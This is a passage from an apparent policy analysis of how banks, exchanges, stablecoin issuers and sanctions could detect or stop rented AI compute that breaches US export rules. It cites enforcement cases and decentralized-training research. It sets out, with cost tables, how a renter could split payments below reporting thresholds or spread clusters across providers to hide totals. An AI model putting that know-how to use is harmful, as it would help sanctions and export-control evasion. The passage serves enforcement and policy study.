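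The ledger trail also stops at every exchange, because customers' coins are pooled there. An investigator can restore the trail with a request to a well-run exchange. If the exchange is abroad, has weak identity checks or ignores foreign requests, the investigator may get a false name or no answer.

### CoinList and the country box

Even an exchange that collects customer details may fail to use them. In December 2023 the crypto exchange CoinList agreed to pay OFAC, the US sanctions office, $1,207,830 over 989 transactions for users in Crimea, which was under a US embargo. The transactions, made between April 2020 and May 2022, totaled about $1.25 million.

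According to OFAC's description of the settlement, CoinList had opened 89 accounts for these customers. Nearly all of them gave Russia as their country of residence, but the addresses they gave CoinList named a city in Crimea or Crimea itself. Those addresses should have stopped the accounts, but CoinList's screening relied on the country the customers had selected, and Russia as a whole was not under embargo.

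The marketplaces' terms of service rely on similar declarations, most of which the Singapore company could make truthfully. CoinList could have caught its Crimean customers by comparing two fields on the same form, but a marketplace's form may not collect the information needed to identify the Shanghai parent.

### Cutting off MEXC

FinCEN can take a stronger measure against foreign exchanges. On 6 November 2026, it ordered US financial institutions not to send funds to or receive funds from MEXC Global, an exchange incorporated in the Seychelles. According to *FinCEN Ordered U.S. Financial Institutions to Cut Off MEXC Global* (2026), the Treasury said that over five years MEXC had handled at least $16 billion connected to cybercrime and to Russian, Iranian and North Korean sanctions evasion. This included $232 million in direct transactions with sanctioned entities and about $1 billion with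 more than 40 Iranian exchanges.

The order is not yet in force. On 4 December FinCEN postponed the start date from 10 December to 9 January 2027 (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Delays MEXC Global Funds Ban to January 9, 2027*, 2026).

The order rests on a law against Russian money laundering that took effect on 1 January 2021. Under this law, the Treasury needs only "reasonable grounds" for concluding that a foreign institution is a primary money-laundering concern, and no court has to approve the finding first. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Prohibiting the Transmittal of Funds Involving PM2BTC* (2024), an earlier order against another exchange, sets out this standard. MEXC was processing more than $1 billion a day in September 2026, so the $16 billion equals about 16 days of its recent business. The order therefore also affects many customers whom nobody has accused of wrongdoing.

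Other exchanges acted before the order took effect. *MEXC Is Being Cut Off From US Banks* (Stone, 2026) reports that Binance said it would decline transfers to MEXC and hold deposits from it for review, and that the founder of OKX warned that funds sent directly from MEXC could be frozen. MEXC says that deposits, withdrawals and trading continue. The order does not seize customers' assets at MEXC.

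The order would affect compute payments indirectly. A renter could still buy tokens on MEXC, move them to a self-hosted wallet and pay a provider on Akash, because the order covers banks, brokers and money-transfer firms, and an individual who rents out a GPU is normally none of these. The provider's exchange could later trace the tokens back to MEXC and hold the deposit.

### How issuers freeze stablecoins

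A stablecoin's issuer can freeze the tokens at a particular address, which no one can do to bitcoin. Once the issuer adds an address to a list in the coin's software, the software blocks any transfer out of it, even if the owner has the private key. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to a victim or a government.

Issuers often use this power. AMLBot, which sells blockchain screening tools, counted about $3.3 billion of USDT that Tether froze at 7,268 addresses between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, Circle froze about $109 million of USDC at 372 addresses. Tether often acts on a police request, while Circle generally waits for a court order or a sanctions listing. In November 2023, Tether froze about $225 million linked to a trafficking and fraud ring in Southeast Asia.

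These averages are roughly $450,000 per address for Tether and $290,000 for Circle, whereas the average Akash lease in 2025 brought in $25. A freeze could still affect a renter who keeps a large stablecoin balance for buying compute, but only before the renter exchanges it for AKT, which no issuer can freeze. Akash no longer takes USDC directly, so a freeze does not affect the credit renters use there. It could affect payments on marketplaces that accept stablecoins, and providers who convert their earnings into stablecoins.

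The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, makes this ability a legal requirement for American issuers. It treats them as financial institutions under the anti-money-laundering laws. They must identify their customers, report suspicious transactions and be technically able to block, freeze and reject transfers that break the law. They must also obey lawful orders to freeze or destroy particular tokens. Foreign issuers whose coins trade on American platforms must be able to carry out such orders too. The act takes effect in January 2027 at the latest.

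In April 2026 FinCEN and OFAC proposed detailed rules for these duties. Issuers would need an anti-money-laundering programme and a sanctions programme. They would have to be able to stop prohibited transactions, including transfers between any two holders and the purchases and redemptions they handle themselves. But their duty to report suspicious activity would mostly cover direct dealings with their own customers. An issuer could therefore be required to freeze a renter's tokens on a valid order even if it had no duty to look for the renter beforehand.

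A freeze also depends on tracing, since the issuer needs to know which address to block. If an address is wrongly labeled, an innocent holder can lose access to their money. The low false-positive rate in the Delft study is reassuring, but it comes from three services, all of which used Bitcoin.

### Tornado Cash and software without an owner

The US government went further in August 2022, when OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer that runs as software on Ethereum. OFAC said the mixer had been used to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. Americans could no longer use it, even to keep lawful payments private.

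Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over its sanctions listing, and on 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest, but the court found that Tornado Cash's core programs were not property because nobody could change them, remove them or stop anyone else from using them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025, and a month later a district court barred the department from enforcing the original listing.

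The ruling covers only programs that nobody can alter, and OFAC can still sanction people and the wallets they own. Developers can also face criminal charges. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion.

The court's reasoning would probably protect a compute marketplace less. Akash's token holders can vote to change its rules, and its core team has intervened in the past. OFAC could argue that someone is responsible for a network under that much control. The machines themselves are property, and their owners can decide whom to serve.

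### The withdrawn proposals and the argument over privacy

FinCEN had also tried to make financial institutions record more names. Its December 2020 proposal would have required banks and money transmitters, including crypto exchanges, to report customers' transactions of more than $10,000 with self-hosted wallets. For transactions above $3,000, they would have had to verify the customer's identity and record the other party's name and address. In October 2023, FinCEN proposed that financial institutions report transactions they suspected of involving a mixer outside the United States.

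FinCEN withdrew both on 5 October 2026, saying it had considered the comments and wanted rules for digital assets to be "fit-for-purpose". The $250 threshold for cross-border transfers was dropped a month later.

If the Singapore company had used an American exchange to move $15,000 of AKT to its own wallet, the first proposal would have required the exchange to send FinCEN a report linking the company's name to the wallet address, a link the ledger doesn't show. A $1,000 purchase would have been too small to trigger either duty, and an exchange in Singapore with no American business would have had no duty.

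The privacy objection is stronger for crypto than for bank transfers because the ledger is public and permanent. A report that names a wallet's owner links them to all of the wallet's past and future transactions, while a report on a bank transfer describes only that transfer. For a company that rents GPUs, those transactions could reveal every machine it has leased and what it paid. The mixing proposal also defined mixing broadly enough to include splitting a payment and using an address only once. People do both for ordinary reasons, such as not wanting a supplier to see their savings.

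Coin Center, a think tank that defends cryptocurrency users, also argued that the $250 threshold would put many people's everyday transactions under surveillance and that the agencies had not seriously weighed the harm to privacy, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *美國FinCEN與聯準會撤回加密貨幣旅行規則提案 250美元門檻喊卡* (2026).

The enforcement case is that an exchange can easily collect names when a customer moves tokens off it, but they are hard to recover later. By the time an analyst traces a payment, the customer may have closed the account, or the money may have passed through a mixer or a foreign exchange that keeps poor records. Automatic reports would also have given officials leads on people they did not yet suspect.

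For rented compute, the privacy side seems to have the better argument, at least against requiring reports on every large transfer. Almost all of the reports would describe lawful purchases, and none would show what the tokens were for or where the customer's parent company is headquartered. American exchanges already have to identify their customers, and investigators who trace a suspicious lease to an exchange can ask for the customer's file. They cannot do this when the tokens come from an exchange that did not check its customers, but the withdrawn proposals would not have made foreign exchanges start checking.

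## How much compute can be bought in small payments

US rules require identifying details only on wires of $3,000 or more, so a renter who kept every payment below that amount would leave fewer records. How much compute the renter could buy depends on the price of a GPU-hour.

### What $3,000 buys

Rental prices for the same chip, Nvidia's H100, vary widely. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual rentals from specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), published on Akash's website, lists $2.73 for Akash and about $12 for the most expensive servers at the largest clouds. The calculations below use $2.75 per H100-hour, which is close to what renters were paying.

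SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a B200 rental price of $3.68 an hour for April 2026. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose during 2026. A round $4 an hour therefore seems reasonable for the end of the year.

At these prices, $3,000 buys about 1,100 H100-hours or 750 B200-hours. That is enough to rent one H100 for six weeks, or a hundred for eleven hours.

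The November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP corresponds to 758 H100s or 334 B200s. At $2.75 per GPU-hour, renting 758 H100s for a month (about 730 hours) costs roughly $1.5 million, or about 500 payments of $3,000.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed to require reporting, costs far more. GPUs spend part of a training run waiting for data. If they average 40% of their full speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations an hour, and the run takes 70 million H100-hours.

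| | H100 at $2.75 an hour | B200 at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs at the 12 million TPP threshold | 758 | 334 |
| Monthly rent at the threshold | $1.5 million | $1.0 million |
| Payments of $3,000 each month | About 500 | About 325 |
| GPU-hours for 10²⁶ operations | 70 million | 31 million |
| Rent for 10²⁶ operations | $190 million | $120 million |
| Payments of $3,000 for the run | About 64,000 | About 41,000 |

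These figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Training at 8 bits could halve the cost, while renting at $12 an hour would more than quadruple it. A renter would need twelve times as many payments to stay below the $250 threshold that FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped.

If the H100 run lasted 90 days, the renter would have to make about 700 payments a day, or one every two minutes. Renting the smaller cluster at the threshold would take only about 17 payments a day, which a busy company could make without looking odd.

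Providers seldom accept small payments for large clusters. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and its prices for contracts of three months or more assume that the renter pays 25% in advance. A one-year contract for 758 H100s would cost about $18 million, so the first payment would be about $4.6 million. The provider would probably question a renter who asked to split that into 1,500 instalments of about $3,000.

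### Dividing the payments, the accounts or the machines

A provider can still see the total when a renter splits the payments to it, because every payment goes towards the same bill. The provider's bank also sees every payment. If they all come from one account, the renter's bank can add them up too.

A renter could also open many accounts at one provider, perhaps in the names of several subsidiaries. The provider would record them as separate customers but would still know how many machines each one had. If the accounts were training one model together, their GPUs would constantly exchange data over the provider's network, which unrelated customers have little reason to do. The provider therefore has the information to connect the accounts, though it may not look. The November rule gives it a reason to look, since it has to trace large customers to their parent companies.

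When a buyer splits its spending among many providers, each provider sees only its own share. If one account pays them all, its bank can still see the total, but it sees only a customer with several cloud suppliers, which is common. If the money also comes from several banks, possibly no single firm can see the total. FinCEN could combine the banks' reports, but only if each bank had found something suspicious to report.

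| What the renter divides | Does a provider see the total? | Does a bank see the total? | Where the machines are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Yes, on one bill | Yes, at the provider's bank | Together |
| Accounts at one provider | Yes, if it connects the accounts | Yes, at the provider's bank, but under several names | Together |
| Providers | No | Only if one account pays them all | Scattered |

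The last row has exceptions. If the renter orders everything through an aggregator such as io.net, the aggregator sees the total. On Akash, anyone can see all the leases, but the ledger does not show which addresses belong to the same company.

Using many providers is therefore the only one of these arrangements that hides the total from the companies running the machines. It also spreads the renter's GPUs across different buildings, connected by slower links.

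### Why training is hard to scatter

During training, each chip processes part of a batch of data and calculates a small improvement to the model. The chips then share their improvements and start on the next batch. They may do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, so a slow connection leaves them idle most of the time.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the extreme case of training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 over home internet connections. DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, sending and receiving one 32-bit update for every parameter would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 of these exchanges, so the run would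 take roughly 5,000 years.

Developers have found several ways to cut the traffic. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing the combined result of those steps. In the original DiLoCo paper, sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. This alone would reduce the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to ten. Sites can also send fewer bits per number, or only the largest changes.

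DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers for large models. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) concludes that large-scale training of this kind needs servers with several GPUs, such as eight H100s. A renter would mostly find those servers at data-centre companies, which are easier to regulate than people with gaming computers.

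The alternative is to split the model itself, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. This lets machines with little memory take part. The method also works better for larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between machines but quadruples the computation they do.

### What scattered runs have achieved

The largest training runs over the internet are still small. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens (pieces of text, not crypto tokens). Nous Research's training run for its Consilience model was larger. *Covenant-72B* (March 2026) described a 72-billion-parameter model trained on Templar, a network that anyone with suitable hardware could join. Templar's earlier model, TEMPLAR-I, had only a billion parameters.

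The start-up Pluralis Research reported a newer run in July 2026. According to *Agora* (2026), 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained the model over 40 days, and owners joined and left throughout.

The last column in the table gives the rent for the same number of operations on H100s running at 40% of full speed in one cluster.

| Model | Parameters | Who could take part | Operations | Equivalent H100 rent |
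|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved participants | 6 × 10²² | About $120,000 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Approved participants | Up to 6 × 10²³ | Up to $1.2 million |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone | Several times 10²³ | About $1 million |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | Anyone | 2.6 × 10²² | About $50,000 |

The operation count for Pluralis-8B is based on the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token and the model's 500 billion tokens. The figure for Covenant-72B is rougher because it assumes about a trillion tokens, as for INTELLECT-1.

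None of these runs comes close to 10²⁶ operations. Pluralis-8B would have needed only about 19 H100s running for the same 40 days, because most home GPUs are much weaker than data-centre chips and the machines in such a network can lose a lot of time to slow connections and interruptions.

The models performed reasonably well for their size. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen2.5-Coder that took a similar amount of compute to train. INTELLECT-1's machines worked independently for about 38 minutes, then spent seven minutes sharing results, so communication took about 16% of the time. *Covenant-72B* reports results competitive with models of similar size trained in single clusters, including Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but acknowledges that the comparison isn't fully controlled because the models used different data. LLaMA-2 also dates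 from 2023, so matching it in 2026 is a modest achievement.

Training becomes less efficient as it is split across more sites. In tests of DiLoCo that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster, but no one has tested the method near that scale.

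### How far scattered training could grow

Epoch AI thinks existing techniques could support much larger runs. For example, it estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1 to be trained over the same internet connections. Since a larger model also needs more training data, training it would take about 64 times as much compute. Epoch AI expects some of these techniques to fail at scale, but it does not expect internet speeds to be the main limit.

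It is more doubtful that volunteer networks can gather enough machines. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Templar, the largest active network, had about one three-hundredth of the computing speed of a leading AI data centre. At Templar's speed, 10²⁶ operations would take three and a half years.

Scattered training has been growing fast, however. The compute used in its largest runs grew about twentyfold a year from 2020, compared with fivefold for leading AI models. If both trends held, scattered training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI considers that unlikely this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has roughly $30 billion of equipment, and that much money would buy an AI data centre capable of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. But Bitcoin miners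 earn money from their machines, and a training network would have to pay its participants similarly well.

The two runs from 2026 do not continue the trend. Twentyfold growth from 6 × 10²³ operations would reach about 10²⁵ by the end of the year, and both runs are far below that.

A company that can afford to rent machines does not depend on volunteers, so Epoch AI's doubts about gathering machines apply less to it. Suppose it wanted to complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days and rented only clusters below 12 million TPP, none linked closely enough to count as one. Without efficiency losses, it would need 43 clusters of about 750 H100s. With losses at the rate found in the DiLoCo tests, it would need around 100 clusters, and the total rent would rise from $190 million to nearly $500 million. The tests covered no more than eight sites, so the real cost could be quite different.

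The payments would also be large, with each of the hundred operators receiving about $1.5 million a month from a customer that had a contract and technical support. Any operator might ask who owned the customer. The arrangement would be expensive and hard to keep secret, but a large technology company could afford it, and none of the operators would need a licence under the present threshold.

Large companies may also spread a run over their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this separately from community training over the internet, and the two are very different to monitor. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would use about as much electricity as a large power station produces, so officials could easily find it. The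 operator would also see the whole run, and the November rule would probably count the sites together as linked data centres.

### Work that splits easily

Spreading machines across locations matters much less for running a finished model than for training one. Each question is a separate job, so a company can send some to a server in Malaysia and others to one in Norway without the two servers communicating. A very large model may need several GPUs in the same server, but not thousands in one building.

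This work is also cheap. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of running freely downloadable models on rented GPUs at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the GPUs are always busy. At those rates, $3,000 pays for about 9 to 25 billion tokens. A GPU that is idle half the time would produce half as many tokens for the same rent.

Developers also use finished models to generate training data for new ones, and this work can be split up just as easily. Generating 500 billion tokens, as many as Pluralis-8B trained on, would cost roughly $60,000 to $175,000, or between 20 and 60 payments of $3,000. Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project generated data this way across scattered machines.

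Small fine-tuning jobs, in which a developer adapts an existing model with extra training, often cost so little that the payment doesn't need to be split. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 300 H100-hours at 40% of full speed, which costs around $800. One or two eight-GPU servers could do it in a day or so, and the developer could pay with a single card charge that no bank would notice.

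Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, falls somewhere in between. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and developers use the results to improve the model. The attempts can run on separate machines that receive updated copies of the model from time to time, but the improvements need a more closely connected group. Prime Intellect used more than 800 scattered machines to train INTELLECT-2 this way from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the answers took about four times as much compute as improving the model. For its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, the company used a central cluster instead.

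A limit on linked GPUs therefore restricts large-scale training from scratch much more than running, copying or adapting existing models. A Chinese company that has trained a model elsewhere could serve it to customers from many small rentals, although BIS also meant the November rule to cover this use.

### How cheaper training changes the figures

The figure of 10²⁶ operations is becoming less useful as a marker for the most advanced models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

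On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and noted that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that the word "most" means the largest Claude models may have used more. That seems right, so the disclosure does not show that anyone can build the best models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

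The same progress also shifts more of the work to reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread across sites. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models scored nearly the same on a measure of their initial training but 130, 133 and 140 points on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan uses these results to illustrate how much reinforcement learning can add. Slow links between sites matter less as more of the improvement comes from generating and scoring answers.

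If a company needed only 10²⁵ operations, it would pay about $19 million to rent H100s, or some 6,400 payments of $3,000. Not every company could keep to that amount, because others don't have Anthropic's methods and a developer also uses compute for experiments before the final run.

A cluster just below 12 million TPP can perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year. A company could therefore rent all of that compute from one operator in Malaysia and pay an ordinary monthly bill of $1.5 million without splitting the payments. The operator would still not need a licence.

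## Who can stop a rental, and on what legal ground

A bank will almost certainly notice a new customer that pays a Malaysian operator $1.5 million a month, but it will usually have no legal ground to block the payments. Closing the renter's account or denying the operator new chips can also stop a rental, and a different party controls each of these three steps.

| Party | What it can stop | What must be true first | How fast |
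|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | A payment, or all business with a customer | A party is under sanctions, the bank knows of an export violation, or its contract lets it refuse | Hours for a wire |
| Card issuer or network | A charge, or all card payments to a merchant | Sanctions, or a breach of the card or network rules | Seconds for a charge |
| Cloud company | The account and the running job | Sanctions, or a breach of its terms of service | Minutes |
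| Marketplace website | Accounts opened through the website | Sanctions, or a breach of its terms of service | Minutes |
| Chip supplier | The operator's next delivery | A missing licence, or the supplier's own decision not to sell | Before delivery |
| Government | Deliveries, payments or, in its own territory, the machines | A legal finding, and often a court order for a seizure | Months or years to prepare, then as little as a day |

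Some of these powers are hard to use against a single renter. A card network that cut off a cloud company would block card payments from all of that company's customers. A marketplace website can close an account, but a renter on Akash with a self-hosted wallet can place orders without the website. A supplier's refusal does not affect chips the operator has already installed. The cloud company has the most direct power because it can switch off one customer's machines and leave the rest running.

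### Why a bank often has to let the rent through

Suppose the Singapore company with the Shanghai parent pays the $1.5 million by dollar wire. Neither company is under sanctions, the operator stays below 12 million TPP, and the money comes from software sales. An unlisted Chinese firm may lawfully pay for compute, so the payment breaks no US rule, even if the bank correctly guesses that the customer is training an AI model.

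The bank could still turn the customer away, since bank contracts generally allow this. But it would lose a profitable account, and the Singapore company could move to another bank. The American correspondent bank could reject the wire too, although it knows little more than the two companies' names.

Filing a suspicious activity report does not stop the payment, and the bank may keep serving the customer while officials decide what to do with the report.

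### What each US list does to a renter

Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex has been on the Entity List since November 2026. The consequences would be very different if OFAC had put it on its blocking list, the Specially Designated Nationals list.

| | Entity List (BIS) | Blocking list (OFAC) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of American chips | Needs a licence | Forbidden to US sellers |
| Account with an American cloud company | Apparently allowed, unless another control applies | Forbidden |
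| Dollar payment through an American bank | Allowed, unless the bank knows of a violation | The bank must freeze it |
| Money in an American bank account | Available | Frozen |

The cloud entry for the Entity List follows from BIS's old position that renting out computing power is not an export. A large offshore rental to Apex would now also need a licence under the November rule, because Apex's parent company is Chinese.

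BIS advises banks to weigh an Entity List entry heavily when they assess a customer's risk. If the listed customer trades in controlled items, the bank should ask it to certify that it has adequate export controls. These are recommendations, and a bank that follows them may still process Apex's rent.

OFAC's list leaves much less room for judgement. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* explains that blocking extends to any company in which listed persons together own at least 50%. If OFAC listed the Shanghai parent, its wholly owned Singapore subsidiary would also be blocked, even though the subsidiary would not be named on the list. OFAC can impose civil penalties without proving that a bank knew whom it was dealing with, so banks have a strong reason to check ownership.

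Blocking would therefore stop a renter's dollar payments for compute almost at once, along with every other dollar payment it makes, from office rent to advertising. That would be an extreme response to a compute contract when the renter is a group as large as Alibaba.

### When a bank knows of a violation

General Prohibition 10 is the export rule against financing or servicing an item involved in a known violation. It can give a bank a legal ground to act against a company that is not under sanctions, but the bank must know about the violation.

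A suspicious activity report can lead to that knowledge. Suppose the Malaysian operator gives the Singapore company 500 B200s without a licence, and that number is above the November threshold. An American bank that serves the operator asks about the large monthly payments, gets no clear answer and files a report. BIS may then send the bank further information establishing that a violation has occurred. From that point, BIS expects the bank to ensure it no longer finances or services the chips, if necessary by ending the customer relationship.

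The operator might reply that it has a licence. BIS does not confirm licences to third parties, so the bank has to ask the operator for a copy. If the application is still pending, the bank can check its status online using the application number.

It is less clear which banking services the prohibition covers in such a case. A loan to buy the servers plainly finances them. Processing the monthly rent is less directly connected to the chips, but the rule also covers servicing an item "in whole or in part". A cautious bank would probably refuse both.

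### Funnull and the cloud companies

The closest precedents for stopping a rental through sanctions come from cybercrime. On 29 May 2025, OFAC sanctioned Funnull Technology, a company based in the Philippines, and its administrator, Liu Lizhi. Funnull was in effect a reseller of cloud services. According to the U.S. Treasury, it bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals, who used them for fake investment websites. OFAC linked Funnull to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI and to more than $200 million in losses by Americans.

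The Treasury describes purchases by Funnull, but Amazon told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that accounts tied to Funnull had obtained Amazon's services by fraud and never paid for them. Amazon would not say whether this involved stolen card details or hijacked accounts. A researcher at the security firm Silent Push said Amazon had confirmed the use of "account mules", people whose cloud accounts others use. With any of these methods, a payment record, if one existed, would have identified the wrong person.

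The money Funnull received was easier to follow. According to TRM Labs, a company that sells blockchain tracing, OFAC's listing included two crypto addresses that had received over $4 million and had direct links to the payment service Huione Pay (*OFAC Sanctions Philippines Entity Including Crypto Addresses For Facilitating Pig Butchering*, 2025). FinCEN had identified Huione as a primary money-laundering concern earlier that month.

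Cloud companies had begun to remove Funnull before the sanctions. Amazon and Microsoft both promised to do so after a news report in January 2025. By late May, according to KrebsOnSecurity, Silent Push no longer saw Microsoft addresses in Funnull's network but still found Amazon ones. Amazon said it had stopped hundreds of attempts by the group that year.

More than a month after the sanctions, Liu still had accounts at several American technology companies. One was a PayPal account in Liu's own name, with a nickname the Treasury had published. The former prosecutor Mark Rasch told KrebsOnSecurity that banks have established ways of checking sanctions lists, while technology companies are often worse at it, especially for services anyone can sign up for with a click. PayPal doesn't fully fit this distinction, because its business is moving money.

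Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (2026) found Funnull's network still operating in April 2026 through new front companies and illicitly acquired accounts at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare. One front claimed to have served customers since 2015, but its web address dated from March 2025. Microsoft cloud addresses had reappeared in the network between June and November 2025. But the cloud addresses behind one of the network's domains now typically lasted about a month, whereas some Amazon addresses had previously stayed in use for five or seven months. Silent Push sells tools for tracking such networks, so it has an interest in showing that the threat persists, but the address records it cites are fairly specific.

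### Zservers and Aeza

Zservers and Aeza are Russian "bulletproof" hosts, which rent out servers and shield their customers from complaints and police inquiries. Zservers leased servers and internet addresses to affiliates of the ransomware group LockBit. When victims or police identified an address, Zservers quickly supplied another, according to TRM Labs' *US, UK and Australia Target Zservers and LockBit Affiliates*. Customers could pay anonymously in cryptocurrency.

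The three countries sanctioned Zservers in February 2025. A day later, Dutch police seized 127 of its servers from a data centre in Amsterdam. Warminsky reports in *Dutch police say they took down 127 servers* that the police had been investigating for about a year. They had noticed the company because it openly advertised that customers could commit crimes from its servers. The raid stopped those machines at once, which the sanctions alone could not have done.

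OFAC sanctioned the hosting company Aeza on 1 July 2025. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, Aeza's customers included the operators of Meduza and Lumma, who had targeted American defence and technology companies with these programs for stealing login details and other personal data. Aeza also leased IP addresses to criminals through a British branch. OFAC listed one of Aeza's crypto addresses, which had received more than $350,000. The owner of that address regularly cashed out through exchanges and payment companies, according to TRM Labs' *US Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Aeza Group* (2025). An investigator could therefore have asked those companies for the names on the accounts.

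Aeza's websites went offline when the sanctions were announced, but its service continued under another name. A company called Hypercore obtained a new network number on 10 July, and Silent Push observed some of Aeza's internet addresses moving to it by 20 July. The United States sanctioned Hypercore as an Aeza front in November (AP, *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations*, 2025). *From Darknet to Disinfo* (Vejnbender, 2025) found Aeza still operating in December, when it was not yet on the European Union's sanctions list.

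Aeza's co-founder responded to one accusation by saying that a drug marketplace on the company's servers had been a reseller's customer and that Aeza had been unaware of it. Companies in the GPU trade have given similar answers.

A Dutch case shows what can happen when a sanctioned host moves to a front company in a country that enforces the sanctions. The EU sanctioned a hosting company on 20 May 2025, and much of its equipment then passed to a newly founded Dutch firm, which investigators believe was a front (Willkie (2026)). A year later, the Dutch financial crime agency arrested two men and seized 800 servers, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* (2026). The allegations remain unproven. Doing business with a sanctioned company is a criminal offence in the EU, and Dutch police warned companies not to serve sanctioned parties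 even indirectly when the EU sanctioned two more Russian hosting firms in July 2026 (Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *New EU sanctions crucial step in international fight against cybercrime* (2026)).

### How far the precedents apply to AI compute

The legal ground for these sanctions does not cover an ordinary AI rental. OFAC acted under an executive order on harmful cyber activity. For Funnull and Aeza, it relied on a provision about activity that threatens the United States and involves the theft of money, trade secrets or personal data for gain. A Chinese company that trains a chatbot on rented GPUs does none of this. To sanction it, OFAC would need another legal ground, or the president would have to create one.

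The Dutch seizures also relied on local law. Malaysian police could not simply make similar seizures, because a rental that breaches only US export rules is not necessarily a crime in Malaysia.

An AI cluster is in one respect an easier target than a scam website, because it is harder to move. A scam website needs only a cheap server and can move overnight, so sanctions on its host may interrupt it only briefly. An operator with 5,000 GPUs can also put a new company's name on the contracts within days, but the machines stay in the same building, and the new company still needs power, space and replacement parts. The landlords that dropped Megaspeed's companies did not need to trace their renters' money first.

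### Yuan payments and payments within a group

A renter can also keep American banks out of the transaction by paying in a currency other than the dollar. The Singapore company's parent could pay the Malaysian operator in yuan through Chinese and Malaysian banks, perhaps using CIPS, China's system for cross-border yuan payments. No American correspondent bank would handle the money, and FinCEN would normally receive no report. The Malaysian bank would still have to follow Malaysian anti-money-laundering rules.

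OFAC's prohibitions generally cover US persons and transactions that take place in or pass through the United States, so a yuan payment between foreign banks could go through even if the renter were on the blocking list. The US Treasury warns that financial institutions may risk sanctions for certain dealings with blocked parties. That risk can deter a foreign bank that needs access to dollars, but a small bank that does little dollar business has less to lose.

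Payments within a corporate group can be even harder to see. The parent might lend money to its Singapore subsidiary or pay the subsidiary's bills, and the group might offset the debts its companies owe each other. If a sister company owns the data centre, the "rent" may be only an entry in two sets of accounts, which an auditor or tax inspector might see but a bank would not.

The November rule covers both arrangements because it applies to the chips, whatever the currency and even if no money changes hands. The operator also has to buy its servers, and American suppliers normally expect payment in dollars. Those payments may reveal the cluster even if the rent does not, although they may not reveal who uses it.

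### A finished model cannot be taken back

US banks generally have 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after detecting the facts behind it, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. If the renter pays at the end of each month, the machines may have been running for 30 days before the bank has a payment to examine.

At 40% of full speed, the 36,000 B200s that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. They could complete most of a 10²⁶-operation training run between the time the bank first became suspicious and its deadline for reporting the suspicion. Officials would then have to read the report, find out what the machines were doing and persuade somebody to switch them off.

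A small fine-tuning job could be finished weeks before the card charge for it appeared on a statement.

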